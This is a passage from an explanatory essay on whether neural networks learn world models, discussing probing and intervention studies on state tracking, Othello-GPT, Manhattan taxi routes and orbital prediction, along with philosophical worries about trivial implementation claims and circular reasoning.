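Similar training can also produce different mechanisms. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track rearrangements of three or five objects, as in the earlier cup task. Their five-object version allows all 120 rearrangements, including those that take an odd number of swaps. They worked out what several possible methods would look like under probing and patching, and found that the trained models matched one of two:

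- **Pairing.** This is the method described earlier, which starts by combining neighbouring instructions.
- **Odd or even first.** The model works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. It then finds the right one by a method similar to pairing.

A probe can read "odd" or "even" from fairly early layers in models that use the second method, but only from the last layer, if at all, in models that use pairing.

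Sometimes two models differed only in the order in which they saw the training data, yet learned different methods. A model's architecture, training examples and success at the task therefore did not determine its mechanism. This also refutes the claim that a transformer must work out odd or even first to track the cups.

The method a model used affected its accuracy on longer lists. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training lists (100 instructions), and beyond that their accuracy fell sharply. Models that used pairing generally handled longer lists than the others, which could still tell odd from even at lengths where they could no longer give the right arrangement. Someone who knew only that two models had passed the same test would have missed this difference, which matters in use.

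Li and colleagues point out that their patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of each method. They use the necessity claim to rule out the method of following the instructions one at a time, because a model that did this would show a certain pattern and none of their models did. Their positive conclusion is less secure, because a method nobody has thought of might produce the same pattern as pairing.

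### Othello, Manhattan and the planets

The best-known search for a world model inside a network used the board game Othello. Researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to suggest mostly legal moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers changed the activations that represented a square, the network's suggestions changed to fit the new board, even if no real game could have reached it.

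Researchers have therefore identified internal states that carry information about the board, and the network uses them. This doesn't show that the network relies only on these states, and Goldstein and Levinstein mention later evidence that some of its success comes from a patchwork of heuristics. Representing the current board is also only part of a world model, which must predict how a move will change the board.

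Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network's outputs fit a single coherent world. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks produced a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also appeared to contain the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

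A network can make legal moves almost all the time while representing very little about the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full on (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of possible boards, and the program's move is always legal on those boards.

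Their tests therefore cover sequences longer than a single move. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations, and two that end at different intersections should have at least some continuations that differ. The random Connect 4 program fails the second kind of test completely, because it never distinguishes one board from another.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It learned to predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have picked this up easily, but this one predicted the forces badly. The formula that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed with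 the sample of solar systems.

The claim that "anything that predicts orbits accurately must know the law of gravity" was already doubtful. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very precisely in the 17th century from geometric patterns such as ellipses, before Newton had explained them. The transformer is a second example of accurate orbit prediction without the law of gravity.

As with other tests of ability, the network may have had something like Newton's law that the extra training failed to bring out. But the researchers wanted to know whether it would use such a law to learn a new task from a few examples, and it didn't. They found something similar in Othello, where networks learning new tasks tended to rely on which moves were legal next rather than on the full board. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because a network can use the board to choose a move without using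 it to learn something new.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer didn't learn gravity, even with up to 20 billion tokens of training data. According to its subtitle, inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, guide the world models that transformers learn. If that is right, a transformer with different biases might learn the law of gravity from the same orbital data.

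Goldstein and Levinstein take the 2024 results to show that networks' internal models vary in how coherent they are, but they still think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They also question whether Othello is a good test. Its rules are like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others, so learning them may not require any model of physical causes.

### When the probe does the work

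A claim about internal states can be just as trivial as a claim about behaviour. Given a written list of the moves in an Othello game, a powerful enough probe could apply the rules and give the colour of every square, even for games it had never seen. The probe would be supplying the knowledge of Othello, even though the list contains the information needed to work out the board. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this possibility for Othello-GPT, and *General agents contain world models* warns that it can be unclear whether a world model is in the agent, the probe or both.

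A flexible probe can also score highly by memorising labels, a point for which Ma and Rui cite a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang. Even a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of activations, can fit any labels for 1,000 examples if it reads 5,000 activations and no example's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Testing the probe on new examples exposes memorising, but it doesn't show whether the probe has learned the rules itself.

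Interventions test how the network responds to a change, but they solve this problem only if researchers restrict how they translate between the network and the supposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such restrictions, and under assumptions they call reasonable, any neural network can count as implementing any algorithm. The claim that a network implements a particular algorithm is then "trivial and uninformative".

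Suppose a machine adds a digit to a number from 0 to 10 by looking up the answer in a table with 110 numbered entries. Its only internal state is the number of the current entry. Someone claims that it works out a carry and a last digit separately. They translate each entry number into a carry, which is 1 if the entry's sum is at least 10 and 0 otherwise, and the last digit of that sum.

To test the claim, we start with 3 + 4 and change the carry from 0 to 1. The supposed algorithm should now give 17. The translation turns "carry 1, last digit 7" into the number of an entry with that sum, such as 8 + 9, and the machine outputs 17. Every other intervention of this kind succeeds too. But the machine never computes a carry. The translation does the arithmetic and selects the entry that the machine looks up.

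### From rocks to neural networks

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a parallel claim about physical objects in the 1980s. He argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computation that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose a computation goes through the states A, B, A, B, A. A rock is in a slightly different physical state each second, so if we label its states in the first, third and fifth seconds "A" and the other two "B", the rock goes through the same sequence as the computation.

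David Chalmers replied that to implement a computation, an object must also be disposed to make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't arise. And if the computation's state has several parts, they must correspond to separate parts of the object. The rock's labels describe only what happened to it, so they don't meet the first condition. The addition table meets the first condition because it would give the right answer to any question in its range, but it fails the second because one entry number has to stand for both the carry and the last digit.

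Researchers usually rule out such translations by allowing only linear ones, in which the value of each variable is a weighted sum of activations. This restriction is justified independently of the desired result, because the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums and can easily use whatever a linear probe can read. If the entries in the addition table are in no particular order, no weighting of the entry number will give the carry.

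However, a network might store information nonlinearly, and a researcher who looked only for linear representations would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the linear restriction, there is no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be. They conclude that interventions are informative only alongside some assumption about how networks encode information. The choice of variables also matters. Vafa and colleagues (2025) note that probes of Othello networks gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces by colour or by whose turn it was, although both labellings describe the same board.

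Committing to a translation before seeing the results also helps. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before measuring what the interventions did. They also acknowledge that some of their checks on internal features were bound to succeed because of how the interventions worked, so they give most weight to effects on the model's output. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) made a similar point when replying to reviewers of *Beyond World Models*. They fixed the level of abstraction in advance because, if researchers can choose any level, "any phenomenon can be retrofitted as a world model".

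Neither restriction is enough by itself. The translation for the addition table contains the rules of addition, so it would succeed even if someone had written it down years earlier. A linear translation can't contain that much, but a researcher who tries thousands may find one that works by luck. Choosing a simple translation in advance and testing it on new inputs deals with both problems reasonably well.

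### Is the argument circular?

*General agents contain world models* also warns in a footnote that a test used in interpretability research "risks circular reasoning". Researchers change an agent's representation of the world and conclude that it has a world model if it then behaves as though the world itself had changed. According to the footnote, requiring this consistency amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions, which by Richens and Everitt's theorem already implies that it has a causal world model.

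An interpretability researcher can reply that they observe consistency rather than assume it. When researchers changed a square in Othello-GPT's activations, the network's predicted moves could have stayed the same or become nonsensical. Changing the rhyme information at the line break had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama, so such experiments can fail.

The worry is partly right, though. If "has a model of the board" just means "responds consistently to changes in its representation of the board", then the last step of the argument is true by definition. But this is only a minor problem, because the experiment has already shown something that the network's legal moves did not. A network that relied only on heuristics could suggest legal moves and still fail the experiment.

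The argument does become circular if the researcher takes consistency for granted. For example, they might test a few squares and assume the rest would work, or keep adjusting the translation until every intervention succeeded. Testing more squares avoids the first mistake, but the second is harder to avoid because a failed intervention may mean either that the network has no model of the board or that the researcher is looking for it in the wrong place. A researcher who always concludes that they looked in the wrong place will never find evidence against a board model. Researchers should therefore decide before the experiment how many failures would count as such evidence.
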